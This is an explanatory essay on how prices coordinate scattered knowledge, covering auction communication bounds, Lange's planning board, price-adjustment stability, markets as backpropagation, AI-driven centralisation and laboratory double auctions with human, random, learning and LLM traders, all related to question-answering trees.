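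The best outcome is for the national operator to get both licences, but separate prices for the two cannot achieve this. The local operator buys neither only if each licence costs at least 8 million, and then the two together cost at least 16 million, which is more than the national operator will pay. Adding a price for the pair, such as 10 million, solves the problem, so the price list needs three entries instead of two.

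L items can form 2<sup>L</sup> − 1 different bundles, and Nisan and Segal proved that exact efficiency can require a price for every one of them. With 30 items, that is more than a billion prices. Their proof uses two bidders whose values mirror each other so exactly that every division of the items is equally good. The only prices that support any such division match the first bidder's value for every bundle, so the messages have to reveal all of those values. In this case, using prices takes at least as much communication as fully describing what one bidder wants.

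Accepting a decent result instead of the best one doesn't help much either. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half the greatest possible value. To guarantee more than half with 40 items, the bidders may have to send about 16 gigabytes, which Nisan and Segal equate to 164 years of continuous typing.

These are worst cases, and Nisan and Segal don't conclude that real auctions of this kind are useless. They want designers to say which kinds of preferences an auction is good for. If a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another, one price per item is enough, and the bidders can find those prices fairly quickly. If all the items are identical, short messages get very close to the best result. In the intermediate case where each extra item adds less value than the one before, exact efficiency can still require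 enormous messages. But a seller who offers the items one at a time to whoever gains most from each will achieve at least half the maximum total value.

The lower bound applies to any arrangement of workers, whether they form a market, a committee or a tree. Suppose a parent node splits a design into 30 yes-or-no choices and gives each to a different helper. If the value of each choice depends on all the others in no particular pattern, there are about a billion designs to compare, and no helper can explain in a few lines what its own choice is worth. Byrnes's engineering team had a mild version of this problem, since the best laser depended on the algorithm. In real designs, the choices rarely depend on each other this much. A laser interacts strongly with only a few components, and messages can stay short if one worker handles all of those. But whoever makes the split must first know which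 components they are, which brings back the worry about the top node.

An order sometimes works better than a price. Segal describes two people who have to agree on one of many options, each of which either suits a person or doesn't. Say there are a million options and about 200 of them, chosen at random, suit each person. The chance that at least one option suits both is only about 4%, so if the first person picks one that suits them, the result is as good as possible about 96% of the time. Naming that option takes 20 bits. By Segal's formula, announcing prices that prove the choice is best would take nearly 300 bits. He suggests that this may be one reason why firms use managers. It also modestly supports the use of trees, in which a parent decides without consulting prices.

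### What the price leaves out

Hayek thought it significant that tin users don't need to know why tin is scarce. That seems right for a can maker deciding how much tin to buy this week, but it is less clear for one deciding whether to spend heavily on machines for aluminium cans. The second decision depends on whether the mine has flooded for a month or run out of ore, and today's price could be the same in either case. A market for tin to be delivered next year would help, but only if some traders know the reason for the scarcity.

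A price can fail to convey any of what traders know, as in an example Segal takes from computer science. Two people each toss a coin in private, and they can trade a ticket that pays one dollar if the coins match. Each sees only their own coin and so thinks the ticket is worth 50 cents. The price can then stay at 50 cents whatever the coins show, and neither person learns anything from it. If one of them said "heads", the other would know what the ticket was worth. This is another case of interacting parts, because the ticket's value depends on how the two coins compare, which neither person can tell from one coin.

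Prices also leave out harm to people outside the trade. Suppose every ton of tin that goes into bronze does 2 thousand dollars of damage to a river. If bronze makers had to pay for that damage, the price of tin would settle at 6.75 and they would use about 8.1 tons. At the market price of 8 they use 10 tons, and nothing in the market shows the damage. Mount and Reiter mention an example of Hurwicz's in which such side effects require larger messages. On VoxEU, Bowles, Kirman and Sethi dispute Hayek's belief that free-market policies follow from his account of prices, and the river example is a good reason to agree with them.

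Kiesling notes that prices reflect only people's decisions to buy or sell. The needs of people with no money don't affect the price, and neither does an idea for a better alloy that its inventor hasn't acted on. The 78 in the tin example measures what users would pay, which may be quite different from how much they need the tin.

A written answer to a subquestion can include all of these things. A node can reply that the mine should reopen in March, or that the cheapest alloy would poison a river, and Ought's limit of 400 characters leaves room for either. But the reader has to interpret a written answer, whereas "eight thousand dollars a ton" means the same to every buyer, because tin comes in standard grades and buyers all use the same money. If a node reports that lemma B "probably holds for large n", its parent has to work out how probable, how large, and whether the proof needs the small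 cases too. The parent may not have time for that, and the helper who wrote the answer never saw the original question, so couldn't have known which details would matter.

A price also gives people a reason to respond to it. *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, an essay from the Santa Fe Institute's press, stresses that for Hayek a price is both a message about scarcity and a motive to act on it. A bronze maker who ignores the rise from 5 to 8 pays an extra 3 thousand dollars per ton. Buyers also don't have to judge whether 8 is the correct value of tin, because a seller who quotes that price will sell them a ton for it. A node that reports a lemma makes no such offer, so its parent has to decide whether to believe the lemma.

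## Planning by prices: a centre that never sees the whole problem

In the tin example, users made good decisions once the price reached $8,000 a ton, but the example didn't explain how it got there. Buyers and sellers normally move the price by bargaining. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who opposed Hayek in the debate, thought a government office could adjust it instead. His proposal matters for question-answering trees because, unlike an ordinary market, it has a top node, a planning board that would send out prices, collect the replies and decide what to send next.

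### Lange's planning board

Lange was answering Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that a socialist economy could not work out how to produce things efficiently. The Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* summarises his reasoning. If the state owns all the machines and raw materials, nobody trades them, so they have no real prices. Without prices, nobody can tell which way of making something costs the least.

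In 1936 and 1937, Lange replied with a scheme that Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* calls market socialism. The government would own the major industries, but people would still buy what they liked in shops. A central planning board would set the prices, and factory managers would take them as given. Managers would follow two rules instead of pursuing profit: use the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand production until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then raise prices where there were shortages, lower them where there were surpluses, and wait for the response before adjusting them again.

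Economists call this kind of search tâtonnement, French for groping. Léon Walras described it in 1874, and later economists pictured an auctioneer who calls out prices, adds up what everyone wants to buy and sell, and allows no trade until the totals match. Lange's board works roughly like this auctioneer, except that factories keep producing while it searches.

The board needs to know how much of each good people want and how much they offer, but not how any factory works. Hayek's objection to gathering scattered facts in one office is therefore weaker against Lange's scheme than against a board that gives every factory detailed orders. His other objection, that the facts change quickly, still applies. The blogger Langbert argues that trial and error fails in practice because a political bureaucracy can't change prices flexibly enough. How much this matters depends on how many rounds of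 trial and error are needed.

### Two divisions and one machine

Suppose two divisions of a company share a machine that runs for 10 hours a day. Division A gains 20a − a² from a hours, and division B gains 16b − b² from b hours. The centre knows the machine's hours but doesn't know either formula.

The centre posts a price p per hour, and each division asks for the number of hours that maximises its gain minus what it pays. For A, this is 20a − a² − pa, which is highest at a = (20 − p)/2. B asks for b = (16 − p)/2. The two requests add up to 18 − p, which equals 10 when p = 8. A then gets 6 hours and B gets 4, for a total gain of 132. No other split does better, and an equal split gives 130.

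To find the price, the centre starts at 0 and after each round adds k times the excess demand, which is the number of hours requested beyond 10. With k = 0.5, the search goes like this:

| Price | A asks for | B asks for | Excess demand | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 7.5 |

Each round halves the price's distance from 8. With k = 2, the centre overreacts. At a price of 0 the excess is 8, so the centre raises the price to 16. The divisions then ask for only 2 hours in total, so the centre lowers the price to 0 again, and the cycle repeats forever. In general, each round multiplies the distance from 8 by 1 − k, so the price settles at 8 only if k is between 0 and 2.

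If the company changed its prices once a quarter, the careful search would take a year to get from 0 to 7.5, and the divisions might have new products by then. So Langbert has a point about slow bureaucracies, but it concerns only speed, and a computer could run all these rounds in an instant if the divisions could reply that fast.

A basic question-answering tree makes only one pass. The top node asks each helper how many hours its division needs, and A's answer is 10 and B's is 8. The total of 18 is too high, so the top node has to cut the requests without knowing which division can better spare the time. If it cuts both by the same percentage, A gets about 5.6 hours and B about 4.4, for a total gain of 131.6. This split is nearly optimal, but only by luck. If B's gain had been 40b − 2.5b², B would still have asked for 8 hours and the top node would have made the same cut, but the best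 split would have given B about 5.7 hours and A about 4.3. The top node could have detected the difference by also asking how many hours each division would want at a price of 4. A would have lowered its request from 10 hours to 8, and B only from 8 to 7.2.

A top node can ask that second question too. It can ask for requests at a price of 0, look at the total, ask again at 4, and so on, using two calls per round. It doesn't need the same helpers each time, because the right reply depends only on the current price. A real manager already knows the division's business, which a fresh helper would have to learn, but the loop needs only repeated questions and a top node that keeps track of the last price. So a tree could add price feedback fairly easily to a problem like this one. However, the problem has to involve an amount of something to share, and most subquestions don't involve one.

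### A coordinator that collects plans

Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, turned a search of this kind into a method that always finishes. It applies to linear programs, problems in which doubling an activity doubles both what it uses and what it earns. The method uses a structure found in many large linear programs, where most limits concern only one part, such as the capacity of a factory's own furnaces, and a few connect the parts, such as a shared budget.

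1. A coordinator announces a price for each shared resource.
2. The manager of each part finds the best plan for that part at those prices, and reports what the plan earns and how much of each shared resource it uses.
3. The coordinator finds the best mix of all the plans received so far, including old ones, that stays within the shared limits. This calculation also produces new prices.
4. The managers reply to the new prices, and the process stops when nobody can offer a plan that improves the mix.

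For example, suppose A now earns 3 per machine hour and B earns 2, and each can use up to 8 hours. At a price of 0, both propose to use 8 hours. The machine has only 10 hours, so the coordinator accepts all of A's plan and a quarter of B's, which earns 28 in total. One more hour would go to B and earn 2, so the new price is 2. At that price, A proposes the same plan again and B can't make a profit on any plan, so the search ends after two rounds.

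The centre never learns why B can't use more than 8 hours. B may have thousands of limits of its own, but the centre sees only two numbers per proposal. It still finds the best plan for the whole company, which is probably the clearest evidence that a top node can do its job without global understanding.

But the centre does a little more than set prices. At a price of 2, B breaks even whether it uses no hours, 2 hours or 8. At a slightly lower price B would ask for 8, and at a slightly higher one it would ask for none. No price makes B ask for exactly 2 hours, so the centre has to tell B to use 2. *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* shows that in many cases no prices will lead divisions that decide independently to choose what is best for the company as a whole.

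Somebody also has to write down the shared limits before the search begins. If both divisions need the same engineer and nobody has listed her time, the method will produce a plan they can't carry out. So the coordinator doesn't need to know what happens inside each division, but it does need a complete list of the ways the divisions affect each other. People in Steven Byrnes's engineering teams lacked this list, since nobody knew in advance that a different algorithm could fix a problem with the laser.

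Software markets have the same requirement. *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) describes WALRAS, a system in which programs plan transport by trading in an artificial economy. Each good has its own auction, the auctions don't coordinate with one another, and a program can trade without being told that others exist. But a designer first has to decide what the goods are, who trades them and how they bid. Wellman's impression was that adding goods slows the search much more than adding traders does, though he had no precise results to support it. If so, a large organisation may be easy to coordinate by prices only when its members share few things.

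### When prices settle

The machine example needed a suitable k, and the centre can't choose one by looking at a single division. Suppose five copies of A and five of B share 50 hours. The right price is still 8, but excess demand is now 40 − 5p. With the k = 0.5 that worked before, each round multiplies the distance from 8 by −1.5, so the price overshoots by more each time. To choose k, the centre needs to know how strongly all the divisions together respond to a change in price. Cole and Fleischer, in *Fast-Converging Tatonnement Algorithms for One-Time and Ongoing Market Problems*, describe the same problem in a method that the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proposed in 1960. The method's prices settle if the step size is right, but finding the right step size takes global information.

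Their own rule uses percentages. If a good has price p, supply w and excess demand z, the new price is

p × (1 + λ × min{1, z/w})

Dividing by supply gives a company with 50 hours the same price changes as one with 10. The minimum limits how much a large shortage can raise the price. The step λ must be no more than 1/(2E − 1), where E is the largest percentage by which demand for any good falls when its price rises by 1%. If E is 3, λ can be at most 1/5, so a 10% shortage raises the price by at most 2%.

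Whoever sets the price of steel can then ignore every other price. Prices can start anywhere and change at different times, and the bound on the number of rounds doesn't grow with the number of goods or buyers. The price setters need to know E, but Cole and Fleischer also give a slower version in which each of them gradually shrinks the step without knowing E. Another version is closer to real markets because people trade throughout the search instead of waiting for an auctioneer to finish it. Sellers in this version use warehouses to cover shortages and store surpluses.

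All these results assume that goods are weak gross substitutes, meaning that when one good becomes more expensive, demand for every other good rises or stays the same. Raw materials, energy and airline seats may satisfy this. Bread and jam don't, because people who give up expensive bread also buy less jam. Cole and Fleischer admit that any broad enough market will contain such pairs.

Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that price adjustment can fail when goods are not substitutes. In his example, three people each start with one unit of a different good. The owner of good 1 wants equal amounts of goods 1 and 2, the owner of good 2 wants equal amounts of 2 and 3, and the owner of good 3 wants equal amounts of 3 and 1. If the three prices are equal, each person keeps half a unit and trades the other half, and supply equals demand for every good.

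Now suppose the prices are 2, 1 and 1. The owner of good 1 has 2 to spend, and a pair of goods 1 and 2 costs 3, so this person buys 2/3 of each. By the same reasoning, the owner of good 2 buys half a unit each of goods 2 and 3, and the owner of good 3 buys a third of a unit each of goods 3 and 1. The totals are:

| Good | Price | Amount wanted | Supply | What happens to the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
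| 1 | 2 | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 1 | nothing |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6 | 1 | rises |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 | 1 | falls |

Only good 1 has the wrong price, but it has neither a shortage nor a surplus, so its price doesn't move. The price of good 2 rises instead. If every price moves continuously in proportion to its own excess demand, p₁² + p₂² + p₃² and p₁p₂p₃ both stay constant. The prices therefore move from (2, 1, 1) through (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) back to (2, 1, 1), and never get closer to being equal.

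People seem to behave in much the same way. In 2004, Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues ran Scarf's economy in the laboratory with human traders, who could post offers to buy or sell at any time. They report in *Global Instability in Experimental General Equilibrium* that prices tended to circle in the direction the theory predicts. When they changed who started with which good, so that the theory predicted convergence, prices moved towards the equilibrium. So prices can circle even without the theory's imaginary auctioneer. Most real markets don't seem to circle like this, even though they contain many complements, possibly because traders who last long enough to notice a cycle can profit by buying each good before its price rises. That would make persistent agents important for stability as well as for credit assignment.

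A cleverer rule could avoid the cycle, but it needs much more information. Cole and Fleischer cite a result by Donald Saari and Carl Simon about fixed rules that use excess demands and their responses to prices. To settle in every possible market, such a rule must use essentially every good's response to every price. With a thousand goods, that is about a million numbers. A centre can manage with as little information as Lange hoped only if the economy is well behaved.

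Traders can also look for prices without a centre. Lock, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Convergence to Equilibrium Prices in Trading Networks*, study pairs of buyers and sellers who take turns adjusting their offers to each other. In one small example, the offers never settle. A buyer would pay 8 for one item or 9 for another but can't take both. The seller can make the first for 6, the second for 7, or both together for 9. Trading either item alone would create a gain of 2. But at the prices they reach, the seller wants to sell both items or neither, while the buyer always wants exactly one, so their offers repeat the same four steps forever. No set of prices would work in this example, unlike in Scarf's economy, where one exists but the search never finds it.

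The same work also shows that if the network of trades has no loops, offers eventually settle whatever the traders' preferences are, even with complements. For networks with loops, Lock and colleagues could prove this only for substitutes and fairly sparse connections, and *Decentralized Trading Networks* (Finster, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to somewhat denser ones. A question-answering tree has no loops, so its shape may be an advantage. But traders in these networks keep revising their offers until nobody wants to change them, while a node in a basic question-answering tree answers once. If the result carries over to question-answering trees at all, it suggests that the single pass is a bigger problem than the tree shape.

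### Prices as derivatives

Once a market has settled, its prices also measure the value of adding a little more of each resource. In the machine example, a price of 8 means that a little extra capacity would add value at a rate of 8 per hour. A whole extra hour would add only 7.5, because the rate falls as capacity grows. The centre can use this price to help decide whether to buy a second machine, even though it still doesn't know what either division does with the first.

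John Wentworth generalises this in *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*. Backpropagation, or backprop, is the standard way to calculate how each part of a neural network affects its final output. It starts at the output and works backwards, and at each step it multiplies the number from the step after by that step's own derivative, which is the extra output per extra unit of input. Wentworth shows that companies in a supply chain do the same arithmetic when they maximise profit. His chain turns natural gas into ethylene, ethylene into polyethylene, and polyethylene into plastic boxes. Here it is with simpler formulas than his and 16 units of gas, counting prices in boxes:

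| Input | Amount | What a company makes from it | Extra output per extra unit | Price of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene | 4 | boxes = 6√polyethylene | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ethylene | 8 | polyethylene = ethylene / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 |
| Gas | 16 | ethylene = 2√gas | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 |

The box maker buys polyethylene until one more unit costs as much as the extra boxes are worth, which sets the price of polyethylene at 1.5. The polyethylene maker will pay half that for a unit of ethylene, and the same reasoning sets the price of gas at 0.1875. We get the same number if we combine the three formulas into one, boxes = 6 × gas<sup>1/4</sup>, and take its derivative at 16 units of gas. The gas company has never seen the combined formula, but it can tell from the price of gas how much another unit would add to the supply of boxes.

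This is a form of credit assignment that needs no global understanding, and a basic tree has no equivalent. A node that proves lemma B receives no signal about whether a stronger version would have been more useful than a faster proof. Some designers of AI agents pass payments back along a chain to provide such a signal. But the arithmetic only works for quantities that can change in small steps, and it is hard to say what a slightly larger amount of lemma B would be.

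The demonstration has limits even for gas. Derivatives describe small changes. At 0.1875 boxes per unit, 16 units of gas are worth 3 boxes, but if the gas ran out, production would fall from 12 boxes to zero. Wentworth also assumes that companies are too small to affect prices and that the market has already settled. Backprop always works from the output to the inputs, but causes in a market can run the other way, as when a gas field closes and boxes get more expensive. He says the directions match only if the price of the final product never changes.

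Wentworth describes a market out of equilibrium as an unusual version of gradient descent, the method of repeatedly taking small steps downhill to find a low point. He covers this in a few sentences and gives no proof. The comparison can't hold for every market, because in Scarf's economy each price responds sensibly to local information, yet the prices together cycle. It is safer to conclude only that prices are derivatives at equilibrium, which a market may not reach.

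### Could AI bring local knowledge to the centre?

All these schemes leave the centre ignorant and work around its ignorance. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI could make the centre much less ignorant by recording knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and processing far more of it than a human headquarters can.

Their model compares two ways of running a company such as a chain of cafés, with either headquarters or the local managers owning the cafés. Ownership matters because it affects how much each side could earn if they stopped working together. A manager who owns the ovens has a stronger reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If nobody else can acquire that knowledge and the ovens are useless without it, headquarters gains nothing by owning them, so the managers should. This result parallels Hayek's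 conclusion that the man on the spot should decide.

Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge, and coordinate all the cafés. With N similar cafés, central ownership is then better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here K is the number of cafés headquarters can keep track of. λ is how many times as valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates that café with others, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.5. If headquarters can keep track of 20 cafés, the condition requires coordination to make effort about 7.6 times as valuable. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, 1.5 times is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership could still be better below these thresholds.

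Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give real examples. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers chose what each shop would stock. These are good examples of local decisions moving to the centre, but weaker evidence about planning an economy, because Walmart buys from suppliers and competes with other shops, so it has market prices to work with. A reader commenting on a pro-Hayek essay from the Cosmos Institute similarly objected that Amazon and Walmart are too easy a model, since they can put a price on everything they handle, whereas an economy also has to deal with things like clean air and trust.

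The essay, as quoted by another reader, raises a deeper problem. A planner would have to model people's expectations, which change when somebody starts planning around them, so there is "no fixed economy waiting to be measured". This resembles Kiesling's point that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody has to choose. A third reader adds that people often find out whether an idea is good by starting a company, but thinks AI could help large firms test more of their own ideas without starting new companies.

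These replies seem strong against complete central planning, but they are weaker against what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict: larger firms and less freedom for local managers. As one reader of the essay says, an economy can become much more centralised without a single planner running all of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that some decisions will stay local. AI may continue to do badly in rare situations with little data, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth when a signal can take more than 20 minutes each way. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, though.

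Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubts that AI must favour centralisation. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much of a café chain's unwritten knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while the local routines are already in the franchise manual. AI could therefore give a café owner the skills of a head office and make the head office unnecessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can flow outwards too, but they think centralisation still has the advantage when the parts depend heavily on each other. It is unclear which effect will be larger, because in their model the answer depends on values of λ and α that nobody has measured for powerful AI.

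Markets don't eliminate the burden of knowledge either. Cosma Shalizi's *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness*, which he calls a "seriously underbaked thought", notes that the standard proof that equilibrium prices exist assumes a market for every good in every possible future circumstance. Each participant would have to follow an enormous number of prices, so an economy might replace one overburdened planner with millions of overburdened traders. He wonders whether there is an exact trade-off between the planner's burden and the traders'.

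Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument favours a centre because the centre can understand more, which is awkward for question-answering trees, since the case for them is that the top node needn't understand much. They also cite studies in which one strong AI agent did better than a team of agents. If such an agent can take in the whole problem, it may have little reason to split it up, except that the people supervising it can't take in the whole problem. In the Dantzig–Wolfe method, the supervisors could at least check each manager's plan against that manager's own limits, and then check that the plans together use no more than the company has.

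## Laboratory auctions with traders who know only their own values

In Dantzig and Wolfe's method, each manager has to find the best plan for a whole division, which can take a lot of skill. Many markets seem to work even though their participants don't plan this carefully. Since the 1950s, economists have tested how little traders need to understand by setting up small markets in which only the experimenter knows the best possible outcome.

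### Four buyers and four sellers

Most of these experiments use a double auction. Buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and everyone hears both. A trade happens when somebody accepts a price from the other side. Most large stock exchanges work roughly this way.

The good traded in the laboratory is imaginary. Each buyer gets a card showing the most they may pay for one unit, and each seller gets a card showing the least they may accept. These numbers serve as the good's value to the buyer and its cost to the seller. Buyers want to pay as far below their value as they can, and sellers want to get as far above their cost as they can. Nobody sees anyone else's card. Each trading period lasts a few minutes, and the experimenter runs several periods with the same cards.

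Here is an invented market, with prices in dollars:

| Buyer | Value | Seller | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 9 | S1 | 1 |
| B2 | 7 | S2 | 3 |
| B3 | 4 | S3 | 6 |
| B4 | 2 | S4 | 8 |

If B1 buys from S1, they gain 9 − 1 = 8 together, and the price affects only how they share it. If B2 also buys from S2, that adds 4, for a total of 12. This is the largest possible gain, because a third trade would have to bring in B3 and S3, and the total would fall by 2 since the unit costs S3 more than it is worth to B3. At a price of 5, B1, B2, S1 and S2 want to trade and the other four don't.

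Allocative efficiency is the traders' total gain as a share of this maximum. Suppose B1 buys from S3, B2 from S2 and B3 from S1. Each trade can benefit both sides, but the total gain is only 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so efficiency is 83%. If B1 instead buys from S4, B2 from S3, B3 from S2 and B4 from S1, each pair gains 1, so nobody has to lose money, but efficiency falls to 33%. The traders' self-interest therefore does not guarantee that the group will do well.

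### Smith's classroom markets

Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) reports on ten markets of this kind, which he began running in 1955, mostly with undergraduates. In the first, 11 buyers had values from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers had costs over the same range. Supply and demand theory predicts six trades at $2.00. No student knew this or could have worked it out from the single value or cost on their own card.

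| Period | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 24 cents |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 16 cents |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 10 cents |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 11 cents |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 7 cents |

The last column is the standard deviation of prices around $2.00. Smith didn't report efficiency, but we can calculate it for the last two periods from his records of who traded. The group's largest possible gain was $7.50. In period 4, a buyer and a seller who should have stayed out traded, which cost the group 50 cents and left efficiency at 93%. In period 5, exactly the right six buyers and six sellers traded, so efficiency was 100%.

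Learning mattered more in a market whose predicted price was $10.75. The average price was $5.29 in the first period and rose to $10.90 by the fourth. Five buyers had values below the predicted price. Three of them bought in each of the first two periods, two in the third, and none in the fourth.

Smith thought this kind of experience was essential, and wrote that he could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium only through some form of learning. In an earlier market experiment by Edward Chamberlin, people walked around and haggled in pairs for a single period, so they had little chance to learn from one another's prices. When Smith let each trader make two trades per period, prices came about as close to the prediction in three periods as they had in six before.

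What the traders learned didn't always carry over to new conditions. The steadiest market was a class of graduate economists, where prices were typically less than 1% from the prediction after the second period. Smith then gave the buyers new cards with higher values. Prices rose above the new equilibrium, and two sellers traded even though their costs were too high for them to trade at either the old or the new equilibrium price. The market had largely recovered by the next period.

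The auction's rules also affected prices. In one test, only sellers could call out prices. Several buyers paid too much in the first period and then became so reluctant to accept high offers that prices stayed below equilibrium. Smith tentatively concluded that even small groups tend towards the predicted outcome if they can't collude and everyone can observe every bid, offer and trade.

*Markets as Economizers of Information* (Smith, 1982) connects these results to the tin market and tests what Smith called the Hayek hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a market can reach equilibrium prices and achieve the gains from trade when information is scattered among the traders, without central direction and without assuming that traders simply accept the going price. Smith compared results from several kinds of laboratory market. In a 2010 paper with the same main title, Al-Ubaydli and Boettke quote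 his finding that the evidence from all three double-auction environments was consistent with the hypothesis, and they examine the question in field experiments.

The results supported the hypothesis, but the conditions were favourable. Each of Smith's 1962 markets had a single good, so it couldn't have the cycles that interacting prices produce in Scarf's economy. His buyers also couldn't resell what they bought, which ruled out the speculation that produces bubbles in laboratory asset markets.

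### Traders that bid at random

Smith's students presumably tried to work out what others would accept. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested whether traders needed to do this. They ran double auctions with human traders, then replaced the humans with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that name prices at random. Some of these programs could trade at a loss, while the rest were restricted so that buyers never bid above their values and sellers never asked for less than their costs.

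*Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) describes prices in the markets without the rule as noise. With the rule, the random traders' efficiency was close to 100%, about the same as the humans'. This surprised economists, who had treated high efficiency as a sign that traders were behaving intelligently.

The market of four buyers and four sellers shows how the rule against losses can make so much difference. Suppose we repeatedly pick one remaining buyer and one remaining seller at random. Each names a random price between 0 and 10, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Without the rule, any pair is as likely to trade as any other. If we continue until everyone has traded, the total gain is the sum of the four values, 22, minus the sum of the four costs, 18. This gives a gain of 4 and an efficiency of 33%, no matter who trades with whom.

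With the rule, the buyer picks a price between 0 and its value v, and the seller picks one between its cost c and 10. If v is greater than c, the chance that they trade when they meet is

(v − c)² / (2v(10 − c))

For B1 and S1 this is about 40%. For B4 and S1, who could gain only 1 between them, it is under 3%, and for B3 and S3 it is zero. If trading continues until no remaining pair can trade without a loss, the expected gain is about 10.8, or 90% of the maximum.

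The rule blocks every trade in which the good costs the seller more than it is worth to the buyer, since at least one of them would lose money at any price. It also makes the best trades the most likely, because buyers with high values sometimes bid high and sellers with low costs sometimes ask low prices. Neither effect requires traders to know anything about anyone else. A real double auction also gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest asking price, which probably explains much of the remaining gap between 90% and Gode and Sunder's result.

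*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, slightly overstates the role of market structure when it draws the usual lesson that results depend mostly on structure and much less on traders' sophistication. An exchange has no information about what a good is worth to each buyer, so it can't stop a buyer from paying too much. In Gode and Sunder's experiment, the rule against trading at a loss worked because each program had the correct figure for its own value and never broke the rule. The name "zero intelligence" is misleading because the programs had this information, though they had no other.

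*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the experiment and finds that the result also depends crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about how traders renew their quotes. A trader who names prices at random can recover from a bad draw if given many chances to name a new price, so repeated attempts may be necessary even for traders that learn nothing.

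### When random traders miss the price

A market can allocate goods efficiently and still produce poor prices. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* notes that random traders' prices were significantly more volatile than human traders' prices. The programs couldn't learn from past trading, so they could not narrow the range of prices from one period to the next the way Smith's students did.

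Random traders' average price can also lie well away from equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other, as Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough*. They predicted the size of the error from probability theory alone, and concluded that prices in the original experiment were close to equilibrium because of the particular markets Gode and Sunder had chosen.

Suppose three buyers each value the good at 8, and six sellers each have a cost of 4. Sellers outnumber buyers, so competition should push the price down to 4. But if random traders meet in pairs as before and trade halfway between the bid and the asking price, the average price is 6. Efficiency is still 100%, because every buyer gets a unit and all the sellers have the same cost. The error would matter to a firm using the price to decide whether to start making the good. If its cost were 5, it would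 expect a profit, but more competitive sellers would take that profit away.

Smith's students had trouble with a market like this too. All the sellers had a cost of $3.10, and prices settled about 20 cents too high because the sellers wouldn't give up their last bit of profit. In a later run with real money, Smith paid traders an extra five cents for each trade. Prices reached equilibrium by the second period, and every trade in the third was at exactly $3.10. Traders who had learned what their rivals would accept, and had a small reason to accept it themselves, found a price that random bidding would miss.

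Cliff and Bruten's traders, called "zero-intelligence-plus" or ZIP traders, also bid partly at random but use elementary machine learning, so a seller that keeps losing sales to cheaper rivals can learn to ask for less. In markets like those of Smith and of Gode and Sunder, these traders came significantly closer to the human results than purely random ones did. Cliff and Bruten describe this as slightly raising the estimate of how much intelligence equilibrium requires. Cliff's *ZIP60* cites a 2001 study in which such traders outperformed people in auctions where both took part.

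A rule against trading at a loss seems to be enough for a good allocation in many markets, but a reliable price needs some learning. Persistent agents and repeated trials therefore matter most in markets where people outside the current round of trading rely on the price.

### Language models at the auction

Random traders may have too little understanding to find the right price, but more understanding doesn't always help. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's first market with AI agents in place of students. Each market had 22 agents running the same language model, and was run ten times. The three models tested, all from early 2026, were GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could see the full history of bids and offers, and were told not to trade at a loss, although the auction software would have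 allowed it.

| Traders | Trades, round 1 | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 6.2 | $2.13 | 79% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 4.1 | $2.24 | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 47% | 67% |

None of the markets converged fully. Only the smallest model's prices drew steadily closer together, as the students' had, and even in the last round they were about three times as spread out as the students'. An earlier attempt, *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024), used 22 ChatGPT agents and, according to Struski and colleagues, found no convergence either.

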